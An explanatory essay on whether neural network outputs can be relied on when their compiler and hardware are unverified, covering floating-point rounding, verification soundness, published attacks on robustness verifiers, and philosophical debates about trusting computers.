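# Establishing the reliability of neural networks when the compiler and hardware that run them are unverified

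## What has to work before a neural network's output can be relied on?

A neural network is a mathematical function that depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. The function takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each thing the image might show. To compute the output from the trained weights, a computer relies on inference code (the program that loads the weights and runs the network), a compiler, numerical libraries, drivers and a chip. These make up the execution stack, and hardly any of it has been proved correct.

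People rely on the outputs anyway. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023) observe in *Floating-point arithmetic* that most users of numerical software in 1985 ran simulations safely on the ground, whereas such software now runs on board trains, aircraft and partly automated cars. Reliability is how dependably a deployed system gives acceptable outputs under stated conditions of use. Warrant is a person's having good enough grounds to rely on the system, whether or not those grounds amount to proof. A network may run faultlessly for years on a chip that nobody has examined, and a careful user may have good grounds for accepting an output that turns out to be wrong.

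### From weights to an output

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier small enough to follow from input to prediction. TorchLean is a framework for building and checking neural networks inside Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The classifier takes an 8-by-8-pixel image of a handwritten digit as 64 numbers and returns ten scores, one for each digit. To get the score for digit i, it multiplies each pixel xⱼ by a weight Wᵢⱼ, then adds the 64 products and an offset bᵢ. It predicts the digit with the highest score. The classifier got 349 of 360 test images right.

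Suppose the image shows a seven. The inference code must first give the network the pixels in the same order and on the same scale as in training. If it reads down the columns where training read along the rows, the network receives a seven lying on its side, but still outputs ten scores with no error message. George and colleagues say that many real failures come from ordinary mistakes like this, in layout, number type, padding or preprocessing.

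The machine also needs a computation graph, which describes what to do with the weights. The graph's nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication, and its arrows carry arrays of numbers from one operation to the next. Developers often pass the graph between tools in a format called ONNX. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) criticise ONNX for having no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what each operation computes. For convolution, the basic operation of many image networks, the only description they found was "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output." Conversion can also change a model's answer. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) compared a model in the TensorFlow framework with a variant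 in another framework, CNTK. The difference between their outputs grew layer by layer until one model labelled an image 0 and the other labelled it 8.

A compiler then turns the graph into code for a particular chip. *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026) describes how typical compilers check that the graph is well formed, rewrite it to run faster and generate the code. For the digit classifier, a rewrite might merge the multiplication and the offset into one step. An error here can produce a miscompilation, a program that runs but doesn't compute what the graph specifies.

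The compiled code usually calls a numerical library for the heavy arithmetic, and the library holds many routines for the same matrix multiplication. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's cuBLAS selects a routine according to the chip and the shape of the matrices, so two generations of chip may use different routines. The order in which the machine adds the 64 products therefore depends on both hardware and software. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) points out that the model's author does not control this order, on ordinary processors as well as graphics chips (GPUs).

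The last thing that has to work is the chip. Specialised units for machine learning often follow their own arithmetic rules. Boldo and colleagues report that these units often lack clear documentation, which makes it very difficult to prove anything about an algorithm that runs on them. Researchers have to infer the rules from carefully designed tests. A defective chip can also return a wrong number without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

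A model can run without failing on several platforms and still give different outputs. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared 87,840 models that ran successfully on every platform in the study. Outputs differed from the baseline for 0.2% of models on AMD hardware and 0.4% on Intel hardware. These are percentages of models, so they do not give the chance that any particular answer is wrong. The causes varied. One operation appeared to be wrong in one padding mode on a single platform. Another gave three different outputs when run 10,000 times on AMD hardware with identical inputs.

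### Rounding and the order of addition

Machines can produce different results for the same computation even when no component is faulty, because of how they store numbers. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant bits and an exponent that sets its scale, like scientific notation in binary. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant bits. The numbers it can represent are evenly spaced between consecutive powers of two, and the spacing doubles at each power of two.

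The sum of two such numbers often falls between two representable ones, so the machine has to round it. The IEEE 754 standard, adopted in 1985, requires each basic operation to return the result that exact calculation followed by one rounding would give. By default, the rounding goes to the nearest representable number, and a tie goes to the neighbour whose last bit is zero. Barring results too large or too small for the format, the textbook chapter *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002) summarises the consequence as

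fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where "op" is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division and fl marks the computed result. The bound u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of one rounded operation. In 32-bit arithmetic it is 2⁻²⁴, about 6 in 100 million. The bfloat16 format, which designers introduced for training neural networks, has only 8 significant bits, and its unit roundoff is 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%.

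Such small errors sound harmless, but take the number 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216. Just above it, neighbouring 32-bit numbers lie two apart, so 16,777,217 does not exist in the format. It sits exactly halfway between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and the rule for ties sends it down. Hence

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1.

In ordinary algebra both expressions equal 1. Every step of the first calculation obeyed the standard, and its only rounding had a relative error just under u. The subtraction was exact, but it cancelled the large number and left only the error. Higher precision only moves the problem to larger numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note that 64-bit arithmetic gives 1 for the first expression, but they build a similar example for that format using 2⁵³.

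A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums. One processor may add the classifier's 64 products one after another, while a GPU splits them into groups and combines the subtotals. Because of rounding, the two totals can differ even if each machine always repeats its own. *OPEN-1B* (2026) therefore distinguishes determinism, where one machine repeats its own result exactly, from reproducibility, where different machines agree to the last bit.

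Researchers differ on how deterministic neural network execution is. Cordeiro and colleagues write that parallel execution always introduces non-determinism. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports from experiments on NVIDIA GPUs that the same hardware, software and input shapes give the same order of addition each time. The hardware fixes the order inside a single matrix instruction, and software fixes it everywhere above that. The one exception the paper identified was a group of routines in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. This second account is supported by measurements, but it helps only someone who knows which hardware, software and shapes were used.

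Whether the last few bits matter depends on the margin, the gap between the highest score and a competing one. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) explains that, for medical images, a numerical difference does no harm while the margin is large and becomes visible when it changes the leading class. A discrepancy in the sixth decimal place changes nothing if the digit classifier gives "seven" 4.1 and "one" 3.6, but if the scores are 4.100001 and 4.100000, the answer may depend on which chip runs the classifier.

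### What a proof about a network establishes

Formal verification means proving that a program has some property for every input in a given set, rather than testing a sample of inputs. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. Turing proved a small statement about each instruction in a short program for computing factorials, then combined these into a proof that the program always finishes with the right answer. Computer scientists call this property functional correctness, meaning that the program matches a mathematical definition of what it should compute.

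No one has a mathematical definition of an image that looks like a seven, so researchers verify narrower properties of neural networks, each with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition. The most studied property is robustness, which means that a small change to the input does not change the predicted class. A robustness certificate is a proof that the network predicts the same class for a given input and every input within a stated distance of it.

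George and colleagues allowed each pixel of a digit to change by up to 0.02. For a classifier this simple, a certificate takes one line of algebra. Against each rival digit i, the worst possible change moves every pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction hurts "seven" most, so

lead after the change ≥ lead before − 0.02 × Σⱼ |W₇ⱼ − Wᵢⱼ|.

Suppose "seven" leads "one" by 0.5 and their weights differ by a total of 20 over the 64 pixels. The worst change reduces the lead by 0.4, so at least 0.1 remains. The prediction is certified if it keeps a lead over each of the other nine digits. In the TorchLean experiment, predictions for 318 of the 360 images were certified, so at least 31 correct predictions were not.

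Larger networks put non-linear functions between their layers, which makes deciding robustness exactly NP-complete, so the known exact methods can take impractically long. Many verifiers, the programs that search for proofs of robustness, compute bounds instead. They carry a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer, and check whether the final ranges still guarantee the prediction. If the ranges grow too wide, the verifier returns "unknown" even if the network is robust.

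Such a verifier is incomplete, but it can still be sound. Szász and colleagues give the usual definitions, in which a sound verifier answers "true" only when the property is true, and a complete one answers "true" whenever it is. A verifier that answered "unknown" to every query would therefore be sound but useless. Incompleteness can leave a user without a certificate for a property that holds, whereas unsoundness can result in certificates for properties that do not.

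A verifier's soundness is also relative to a particular model of the network. The algebra above concerns the theoretical model, which is the network as a mathematical function in exact real arithmetic. The deployed model is what a particular execution stack computes from the same weights, including rounding, and it sometimes allows several possible outputs for the same input. Szász and colleagues treat the two models as different mathematical objects, and a verifier that is sound for the theoretical model need not be sound for the deployed one.

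### What the proof takes on trust

Every guarantee has a trusted computing base, the components that are assumed to be correct without being checked. If one of them is wrong, the guarantee may be worthless. For the certificate on the seven, the base includes the tool that exported the graph, the verifier, and the compiler and chip that ran the verifier.

Verification researchers shrink this base by separating the search for a proof from the checking of it. A verifier is a large program tuned for speed, but it can output a proof for a much smaller program to check. That checker also needs scrutiny. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the checker built into Marabou, a leading verifier, is a C++ program that itself uses floating-point arithmetic. Other researchers built a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a language that allows exact arithmetic and formal proofs about the checker, but the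 result is slower.

TorchLean works the same way, with Lean as the checker. On a benchmark of 30 problems, an external solver running on a GPU found bounds that would settle 13, while the methods inside Lean settled at most 6. George and colleagues count the solver's results as established only once Lean has replayed them. Even the replay used the machine's floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's logical core cannot inspect, so that arithmetic stayed in the trusted computing base.

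Still more has to work when the claim is about an actual run. George and colleagues' proofs do not cover their GPU routines, so they require the routines to agree with the formal definitions under declared conditions. Where they have only tested this agreement, they record it as an assumption. A claim that the "seven" on the screen would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 0.02 therefore depends on the whole execution stack.

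### Three questions, and two meanings of "program"

Someone deciding whether to rely on that "seven" faces three separate questions:

- Does the learned function suit its task?
- Has anyone proved the stated property of that function?
- Did the machine compute that function?

Answering one of these questions well does not settle the other two. The classifier misclassified 11 test images, and flawless hardware alone would not correct those errors. A robustness certificate can hold for a misclassified image, in which case it guarantees that small changes to the image will not change the wrong answer. An excellent classifier with a valid certificate can still be miscompiled. Doubts about the compiler and the chip affect how far we can rely on a proof in practice and whether we can trust that the machine computed the right function. Whether that function was a good choice is a separate question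 that depends on training data and knowledge of the task.

Requiring "the program" to be correct is ambiguous in the same way. "The program" can mean the inference code, which people wrote and which can have a specification. For the digit classifier, that specification is to multiply, add and compare. It can also mean the learned function, which came from training and usually has no specification beyond the examples. A proof that the inference code is correct would show that the machine applies the weights correctly, even if the weights are bad.

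One exception is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks compress a very large table of rules, so their outputs can be compared with the table. Its engineers also wrote down nine properties, including that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing.

The inference code's specification has to define which results of a floating-point sum are correct. An instruction to add 64 products determines one real number but not the order of addition, so two machines that both follow IEEE 754 can return different totals. The specification could prescribe an order, accept a range of results, or require the exact sum rounded once at the end. *CertiSum* (2026) shows that the last of these gives the same result in any order, provided the machine's accumulator is wide enough to avoid rounding along the way.

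## Must program, compiler and hardware be shown correct before reliance is warranted?

Once the inference code has a specification, a user can ask whether the machine meets it, and whether it is reasonable to rely on the network before anyone knows the answer. A cautious engineer might argue as follows:

1. A person has warrant to rely on an output only if someone has shown that the process behind it is reliable.
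2. For a neural network, that process includes the inference code, the compiler and the hardware.
3. Nobody has shown that those parts are correct.
4. So nobody has warrant to rely on the output.

The argument switches from "reliable" to "correct", which means something different. A compiler can contain hundreds of bugs, none of which affect the few operations that a digit classifier uses. The conclusion follows only if showing that a process is reliable requires first showing that its parts are correct.

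The answer also depends heavily on what "shown" means. If it means "proved", the program, the compiler and the hardware each need a proof of correctness. If it means only that someone has adequate evidence, that evidence might include proofs, test results, fault records or agreement between different machines, and it may concern each part separately or the system as a whole. For example, someone who runs the digit classifier on 360 labelled images learns something about the weights, the compiler and the chip together, even without knowing who made the chip.

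On the strong reading, every part must be shown correct, and practically no network in use meets that requirement. Verified compilers exist, but a compiler is only one layer of the stack. Most spreadsheets and payroll systems also fail the requirement, so it would rule out relying on far more than neural networks. On the weak reading, the answer depends on the system. There may be years of relevant evidence for a small network on a processor that never changes, but very little for the present configuration of a language model whose provider keeps replacing chips and libraries.

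### Where the requirement comes from

The dispute began in mathematics. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share one. Their argument left 1,834 cases to check. Duede and Davey recount in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that a supercomputer worked on these for over a month, and that the full proof is too long for any person to check step by step. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that belief in the theorem therefore depended on an extra premise, that carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims. This premise concerns how equipment performs, so pure reasoning cannot establish it. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem only empirically, much as they might know the result of an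 experiment.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed in 1980 that this knowledge was empirical, but they denied that the computer had made it so. According to Secco and Pereira's *Proofs Versus Experiments* (2017), Detlefsen and Luker held that calculation is partly empirical whether a person or a machine does it. Anyone who uses the result of a long multiplication assumes that whoever did it made no mistake. Errors in human proofs can also go unnoticed for years. Alfred Kempe published a supposed proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and according to Gonthier's *Formal Proof*, the Royal Society took ten years to realise it was wrong. The logician Dag Prawitz accepted that a proof involving big computations is partly empirical, but thought that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

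Some computer scientists complained that nobody had formally verified Appel and Haken's programs. Appel answered that a worried reader could write a new program for another computer and rerun the check on the same inputs. Such a rerun would count as evidence only on the weak reading of the requirement, and the critics were assuming the strong one.

Other computer scientists were by then trying to prove programs correct. Tony Hoare had claimed that anyone could in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text, by "purely deductive reasoning". Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked this project in 1979. As Barwise summarises their objection in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, mathematicians come to accept a proof because their colleagues read it and look for mistakes, but hardly anyone will read a long and boring proof about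 a program. If De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right, a purported proof that a compiler is correct would be weaker evidence than it sounds. Proof-checking software can now do much of this reading, but then the user has to trust that software.

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler with two hidden alterations. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it put both alterations into the new compiler. The programmer could then delete the alterations from the source code, and someone who read the source of both programs would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code underneath it. For a neural network, this means that a careful reading of the inference code, or even a proof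 about it, gives little assurance about the running program unless there is some reason to trust the compiler.

### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that program proofs could never do what Hoare wanted, because a proof about an algorithm cannot guarantee what the running program will do. Mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object. A running program is part of a physical system, and people learn how physical systems behave by observing them, which never gives certainty.

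The article provoked angry letters, but some of the more thoughtful critics conceded much of this. Barwise reports that Bevier, Smith and Young considered the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart too small to matter. They described verification as a physical science that aims at highly accurate predictions, not certainty. Dobson and Randell accused verification researchers of overselling their work, and Fetzer of confusing the reasons a program runs correctly with the reasons for believing that it does. They regarded a correctness proof as evidence that certain kinds of error could not occur.

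Barwise answers that program verification is applied mathematics, and no stranger than the rest of it. A theorem about a model of a computer applies to the physical computer to the extent that the model fits. Usually nobody can prove that a model fits, but people can have good reasons to think it does, especially for a machine they built and understand. Those reasons are weaker for specialised machine-learning units whose arithmetic is undocumented.

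Paulson returned to the dispute in 2025 in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. He points out that physics also consists of theorems about mathematical models, and that these models have been accurate enough to land people on the moon. In his view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary, which few engineers would claim. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, who works on the verified operating system kernel seL4, what his team still tests. Klein's list included code that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations that the proof does not cover, timing, and whether the kernel's interface is what its designers intended.

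Paulson is just as wary of relying on tests alone. A driver who tries a car on an ordinary road can predict fairly well how it will handle a steep hill. Software can't be predicted this way, and he compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A miscompiled network could likewise have a fault that appears only for one unusual input size.

Fetzer's argument counts more against the strong reading of the requirement than against relying on computers. If nobody can prove how a physical object will behave, then no chip, thermometer or bridge can meet the strong reading, which would make all reliance on instruments unwarranted. Few people would accept that consequence, and the obvious alternative is to drop the demand for proof. The argument does not affect the weak reading, because Fetzer never denied that people can have good empirical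 evidence about machines.

### Does someone have to show reliability first?

The engineer's argument assumes that no one should rely on a process until someone has shown it to be reliable. Tyler Burge rejected this assumption for at least some uses of computers. A review of his *Cognition through Understanding* explains that he distinguishes two kinds of warrant, justification and entitlement. A person has a justification for a belief when she can cite good reasons for it, but she can be entitled to a belief without being able to cite any.

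Burge's main example is memory. A mathematician who needs a lemma she remembers proving that morning does not first test her memory and calculate its error rate. As Duede and Davey present his view, she is entitled to rely on what she seems to remember unless she has reason to doubt it. In a 1998 lecture, Burge extended this to Appel and Haken's computer. The program did what they would have done by hand, only much faster, and at any moment they could in principle say which case it was checking and how. They were therefore entitled to accept its output without positive evidence that it was working, as long as they had no reason to think it was malfunctioning.

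Duede and Davey, who defend Burge, accept that even with this default, people had to test the computer and the program before they could treat them as capable of doing the reasoning. Those tests were necessary even though they are not part of the argument for the theorem. A new chip with no history would not qualify for the default merely because nobody had yet complained about it.

Duede and Davey also deny that the entitlement extends to the outputs of neural networks. They imagine a network that learns to tell whether a graph is four-colourable, never makes a mistake in testing, and then reports that all 1,834 cases are colourable. Since nobody knows what method the network follows, nobody can regard it as carrying out their own reasoning. Its record may still be strong inductive evidence for the answer. Burge made a similar point about a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can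 follow.

A user of the digit classifier may believe both that the machine multiplied and added the numbers correctly and that the image shows a seven. Burge's default could plausibly cover the belief about the arithmetic, because a person could do the same sums by hand. It does not cover the belief that the image shows a seven, for which the evidence has to come from the classifier's performance and from knowledge of the task.

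The default entitlement to trust a computer also gives way when there is a specific reason for doubt. The general knowledge that computers sometimes fail should not count as such a reason. Memory sometimes fails too, and if knowing this were enough, nobody would ever be entitled to trust either. But a report that a compiler mishandles one padding mode removes the entitlement for networks that use that mode, and their users then need evidence.

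### Reliability without looking inside

Juan Durán offers a second approach that doesn't require proofs of the parts, though it does require evidence. He starts from process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* adapts this theory to algorithms. In his version, a user can be justified in believing an output without knowing how the algorithm works inside, if suitable "reliability indicators" support it. Some indicators concern technical quality, such as how engineers design, code and maintain the system. Others concern the science built into the algorithm, or how scientists and the public scrutinize its results. No indicator guarantees reliability, and the weight of each can vary from case to case.

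Durán therefore holds that high accuracy is not enough to justify believing a network's output. He discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals". They reported an accuracy of about 95%, which fell to 48% when they retrained the network with random labels, suggesting that it had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán replies that no theory of crime connects the shape of a person's mouth to criminality, so the score gives no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal. Better evidence about the compiler or the chip would not supply that justification.

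Paul Humphreys objected to the whole approach in a 2020 talk. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) explains the objection with an algorithm that identifies suspects from their faces. The algorithm may be right so often that one mistake hardly changes its success rate. But if that mistake places an innocent person at the scene of a crime, Humphreys thinks users have grounds to stop calling the algorithm reliable. He called such cases statistically insignificant but serious errors.

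Durán gives an example from ordinary software. About 37 seconds after the launch of the first Ariane 5 rocket, its guidance system failed to convert a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer because the number was too large. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight path. Anyone judging the module only by its past successes would have considered it reliable until the launch.

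Durán replies by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. If a serious error does not recur when the algorithm runs again under similar conditions, users may attribute it to bad luck and keep their assessment of the algorithm. If independent runs repeat the identical error, chance is a poor explanation and users should look for a fault in the indicators they relied on. The remedy depends on the fault. When people began wearing surgical masks, users of face recognition could suspend their trust until someone adapted the algorithm. An indicator that was wrong from the start, such as facial shape as a sign of criminality, has to be replaced. In other cases an indicator was missing, as when a drug-monitoring system wrongly flagged a patient for drug-seeking because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán says doctors should have checked her history.

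The rerun test works better for some machine faults than for others. If a stray particle flips one bit, a second run will probably give the right answer. A miscompilation will usually give the same wrong answer each time, so rerunning shows that the error is systematic but not where it comes from. A chip that fails only when hot can be mistaken for one that suffered a random error, because it may give a wrong answer once and a right answer an hour later. For simplicity, Durán treats errors from poor programming and errors from bit flips as indistinguishable, but an engineer deciding whether to replace the compiler or the chip has to tell them apart.

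A user must also notice an error before rerunning anything. People often use a network because they don't know the right answer, so they may never suspect a plausible wrong one. Sometimes, as with the Ariane 5 rocket, it is too late to rerun the program once the error appears. Durán accepts this and treats Ariane 5 as a case in which engineers relied on the wrong indicator.

Humphreys is right that errors must be weighed as well as counted. It doesn't follow that one grave error should end all reliance, and Durán reasonably asks whether Humphreys is demanding certainty. We can instead require more serious errors to be rarer. A rocket needs a far lower failure rate than a machine that sorts parcels, so its users need stronger evidence, which tests alone may be unable to supply. The weak reading of the requirement then becomes stricter for dangerous uses without becoming the strong reading.

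### Does the network's reliability depend on the computer?

The engineer's second premise, that the process behind an output includes the compiler and the chip, seems hard to deny. Duede (2022), however, argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that a deep learning model depends on the computer "but not for its reliability". He compares the model with two kinds of scientific instrument. A Geiger counter works because radiation physically causes an electric charge inside it, so a user's trust rests on that causal process. A computer simulation works because it follows a sound mathematical procedure. A person who carried out the same procedure with pen and paper, without mistakes, would in principle get equally good results.

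Duede places deep learning closer to the simulation, because a trained network is one very large mathematical function. The computer is needed only because nobody could evaluate the function by hand in a reasonable time. He adds that digital computers are well understood, and that we have enough justification to believe they are reliable under the right conditions.

Duede is far less confident about the function itself. Networks that score equally well on the same test data can behave very differently in use. In many fields, unusual events are much more common than a normal distribution would suggest, so even a large test set may miss important ones. With a simulation, scientists can examine the principles behind the procedure to see where it will fail, but they cannot do this with a network whose workings they don't understand. Duede concludes that test accuracy alone does not justify belief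 in a network's reliability. He does think scientists can be justified in this belief, partly through new experimental methods for studying how networks behave.

His claim about the computer is true of the theoretical model, almost by definition. A function in exact arithmetic is as accurate as it is, whichever chip someone later buys. But users receive outputs from the deployed model, and for that model the claim is a factual one. A simple inequality separates the two sources of error:

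P(output is wrong) ≤ P(function gives the wrong answer) + P(machine's answer differs from the function's).

The digit classifier got about 3% of its test images wrong. If the execution stack changed one answer in 100,000, it would add at most 0.001 percentage points to the error rate, and Duede could reasonably ignore it. The stack matters more as the evidence about the function gets stronger. For example, if a valid robustness certificate covers an image, the function cannot break the certified property, so the first term is zero and any remaining risk that the running classifier will break it comes from the stack.

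The 3% figure also came from running the classifier on a particular machine, so it measures the function and the stack together. If engineers move the weights to another chip, the test result carries over only to the extent that the two machines produce the same outputs.

Duede's claim about the computer would be doubtful if the same weights had noticeably different accuracy on two ordinary stacks, or if chips silently changed answers about as often as the network itself made mistakes. It would also be doubtful if average accuracy stayed the same but the differences in answers were concentrated in a small group of inputs, such as scans showing a rare disease. Networks that behave well on one stack and badly on another would be a still more direct counterexample.

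The converted model changed its label, and a few models in *Mind the Gap* gave different outputs on different platforms. These cases show that the computer can affect reliability, but they do not prove Duede's claim. Testing that claim would require knowing what proportion of a typical network's answers change in these ways.

### The regress

Suppose someone tries to satisfy the strong reading anyway by proving her compiler correct. The proof runs to many thousands of steps, so she checks it with a proof checker, which is itself a program. Pollack, in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997), asks how anyone can believe the checker's answer without also trusting the compiler that processed the checker, the operating system and the hardware. On the strong reading, each of these needs a proof too, and something has to check those proofs. If she read one of them herself instead, she would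 be relying on her eyes and memory, which nobody has proved correct either.

No finite series of proofs escapes this regress, so nobody can satisfy the strong reading. Such proofs are still useful because they can shift our reliance to better-tested tools. In a later version of the four-colour proof, the Coq proof checker verified both the mathematics and the computation. The result still depends on a processor, an operating system, a compiler and Coq itself. But people constantly test these general-purpose tools on unrelated work, and the tools have a much longer record than Appel and Haken's original programs, which served one theorem.

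The weak reading, unlike the strong one, can stop the regress because evidence can be useful without being certain. Pollack answers doubts about a checker by suggesting that other people check the same formal proof independently. *Computer-verified theorems*, a post on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, describes a similar approach from the mathematician Thomas Nicely. He recommended repeating a long computation with a different processor, surrounding hardware, operating system, application software and algorithm. All five had failed at some stage of his own project. According to the post, such repetition cannot match the certainty of a proof that people can read, but it can give "moral" certainty.

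Independent checks are powerful when their failures are unrelated. If two such machines each give a wrong answer once in 1,000 runs, both will be wrong on the same run about once in a million. But if they share a numerical library that gives both the same wrong answer once in 10,000 runs, they will agree on a wrong answer at least that often, and adding more machines with the same library will not expose those errors. Thompson's compiler is the extreme case, since every program built with it may carry the same hidden alteration.

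Repeating a computation also doesn't reveal every kind of error. Pollack distinguishes whether a formal proof is valid from whether it proves what its author claims, and he sees no technical answer to the second question. Similarly, two machines can agree perfectly on a network's output even when the network receives its images sideways. Another post in the same thread describes a program that continues running without reporting a wrongly set file permission. Two runs with the same setting could go wrong in the same way.

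The weak reading also leads to a regress if it demands evidence for every tool used to gather evidence, because even the record that two machines agreed is a file that someone reads on a computer. The user therefore has to accept some tools without a further check. Burge's default gives a principled place to stop by letting the user accept a tool that has passed ordinary tests and that nobody has a specific reason to doubt. A text editor displaying two numbers usually meets that standard, but a newly released accelerator with undocumented arithmetic does not. Even repeated agreement with a second accelerator of the same design would not rule out a design fault, since both would share it.

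## What does a proof about a network say about the network as it runs?

Suppose one of the tools a user accepts without further checks is a verifier, and it gives her a robustness certificate for the "seven". The certificate is about the theoretical model, so it applies to her machine only to the extent that the machine and the model agree on every input the certificate covers.

### Two verification problems

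Write f(x) for the scores that the theoretical model gives for input x. Write F(x) for the set of all scores that the deployed model might give. If the machine is known and always repeats itself, F(x) has a single member. It has more if the order of addition can vary, or if nobody has settled which machine will run the network. Let R be a region of inputs, such as all images within 0.02 per pixel of the "seven", and let Q be a property of the scores, such as "seven scores highest". There are then two problems to solve:

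- The theoretical problem is whether f(x) has property Q for every x in R.
- The deployed problem is whether every member of F(x) has property Q, for every x in R that the machine can represent.

A verifier is theoretically sound if it answers "true" only when the answer to the theoretical problem is yes, and practically sound if the same holds for the deployed problem. Szász and colleagues argue that users need practical soundness, but that verifier developers have supplied theoretical soundness at best.

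A property proved for a network's theoretical model may not hold when the network runs. For a network that computes (x + 1) − x, a theoretically sound verifier may certify that the output is never 0, but a 32-bit machine outputs 0 when x = 2²⁴. Conversely, a verifier that modelled the machine perfectly would be theoretically unsound, because it would certify that the output for 2²⁴ is 0, which is false in the theoretical model.

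A verifier that assumes real numbers can also raise false alarms. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its counterexamples may not be counterexamples on the floating-point implementation, and that this has happened on benchmarks from the field's annual competition. Users can easily expose a false alarm by running the counterexample on their own machines, but they cannot check a certificate this way because it covers far more inputs than they could run.

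### Counterexamples on ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched systematically for false certificates. They trained small, ordinary image classifiers to resist small changes to the input, using two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the network and the property into an optimisation problem. A commercial solver then looks for the input in the region that comes closest to breaking the property.

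A complete verifier certifies an image even if the correct class leads by a tiny margin, and Jia and Rinard's search exploits this. They dimmed a certified test image, querying the verifier at each brightness, until they had one brightness that it certified and another, lower by less than one part in ten million, that it did not. In the region around the dimmed image that was certified, they found the input on which the correct class had the smallest lead. They then randomly changed patches of that input by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, keeping it inside the region, until rounding made the network assign it to another class.

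Such barely certified images exist for practically every network. The smallest lead within the region changes continuously as the central image changes. It is positive around an image that the network classifies robustly and negative around an image that it assigns to another class. As the first image gradually changes into the second, the smallest lead must therefore take every small positive value, including values smaller than the machine's rounding errors. Better training cannot remove these images, although it can make them harder to come across.

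Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of convolution, two for ordinary processors and three for GPUs. For 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found an input that the implementation misclassified although the verifier had ruled this out. Of these 82, 66 involved CIFAR10 images. The implementation based on the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, while the other four each failed in between 8 and 18. So for the same weights, the same certificate could be false on one implementation while the search found no counterexample on another.

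The result is weak evidence of how often certificates fail in ordinary use, because the researchers tuned every image to the edge of what the verifier would certify. They also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that computes bounds, which certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds were too loose to certify such close results, which happened to protect its users from rounding errors.

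That protection disappears if an attacker can choose the network as well. Jia and Rinard built a network with two scores, one fixed at 10⁻⁷ and the other equal to zero throughout the region in exact arithmetic. CROWN correctly proved that the fixed score is always higher. But on all five implementations, Jia and Rinard found inputs for which rounding raised the other score above 10⁻⁷. An attacker can multiply both scores by ten million at the end so that they don't look oddly small to a buyer.

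### A verifier that is wrong about the theoretical model

Verifiers also run on computers, and their arithmetic can go wrong. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) attacked MIPVerify through the solver it relies on. Their network contains a neuron that adds a very large number ω, its negative −ω, and 1. They assumed that the running network adds the 1 last, which gives the correct answer of 1. The solver, however, rearranges the problem by methods that are often secret. If it adds the 1 to ω first, and ω is above 2⁵³, the 1 is lost to rounding even in 64-bit arithmetic, and the solver calculates the neuron's output as 0.

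The researchers tried 500 versions of the network with 17 values of ω each, and three solvers. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time. Weights that large are easy to spot, so the researchers also replaced ω with a product of modest weights spread over 20 or 50 layers, and MIPVerify was wrong almost as often.

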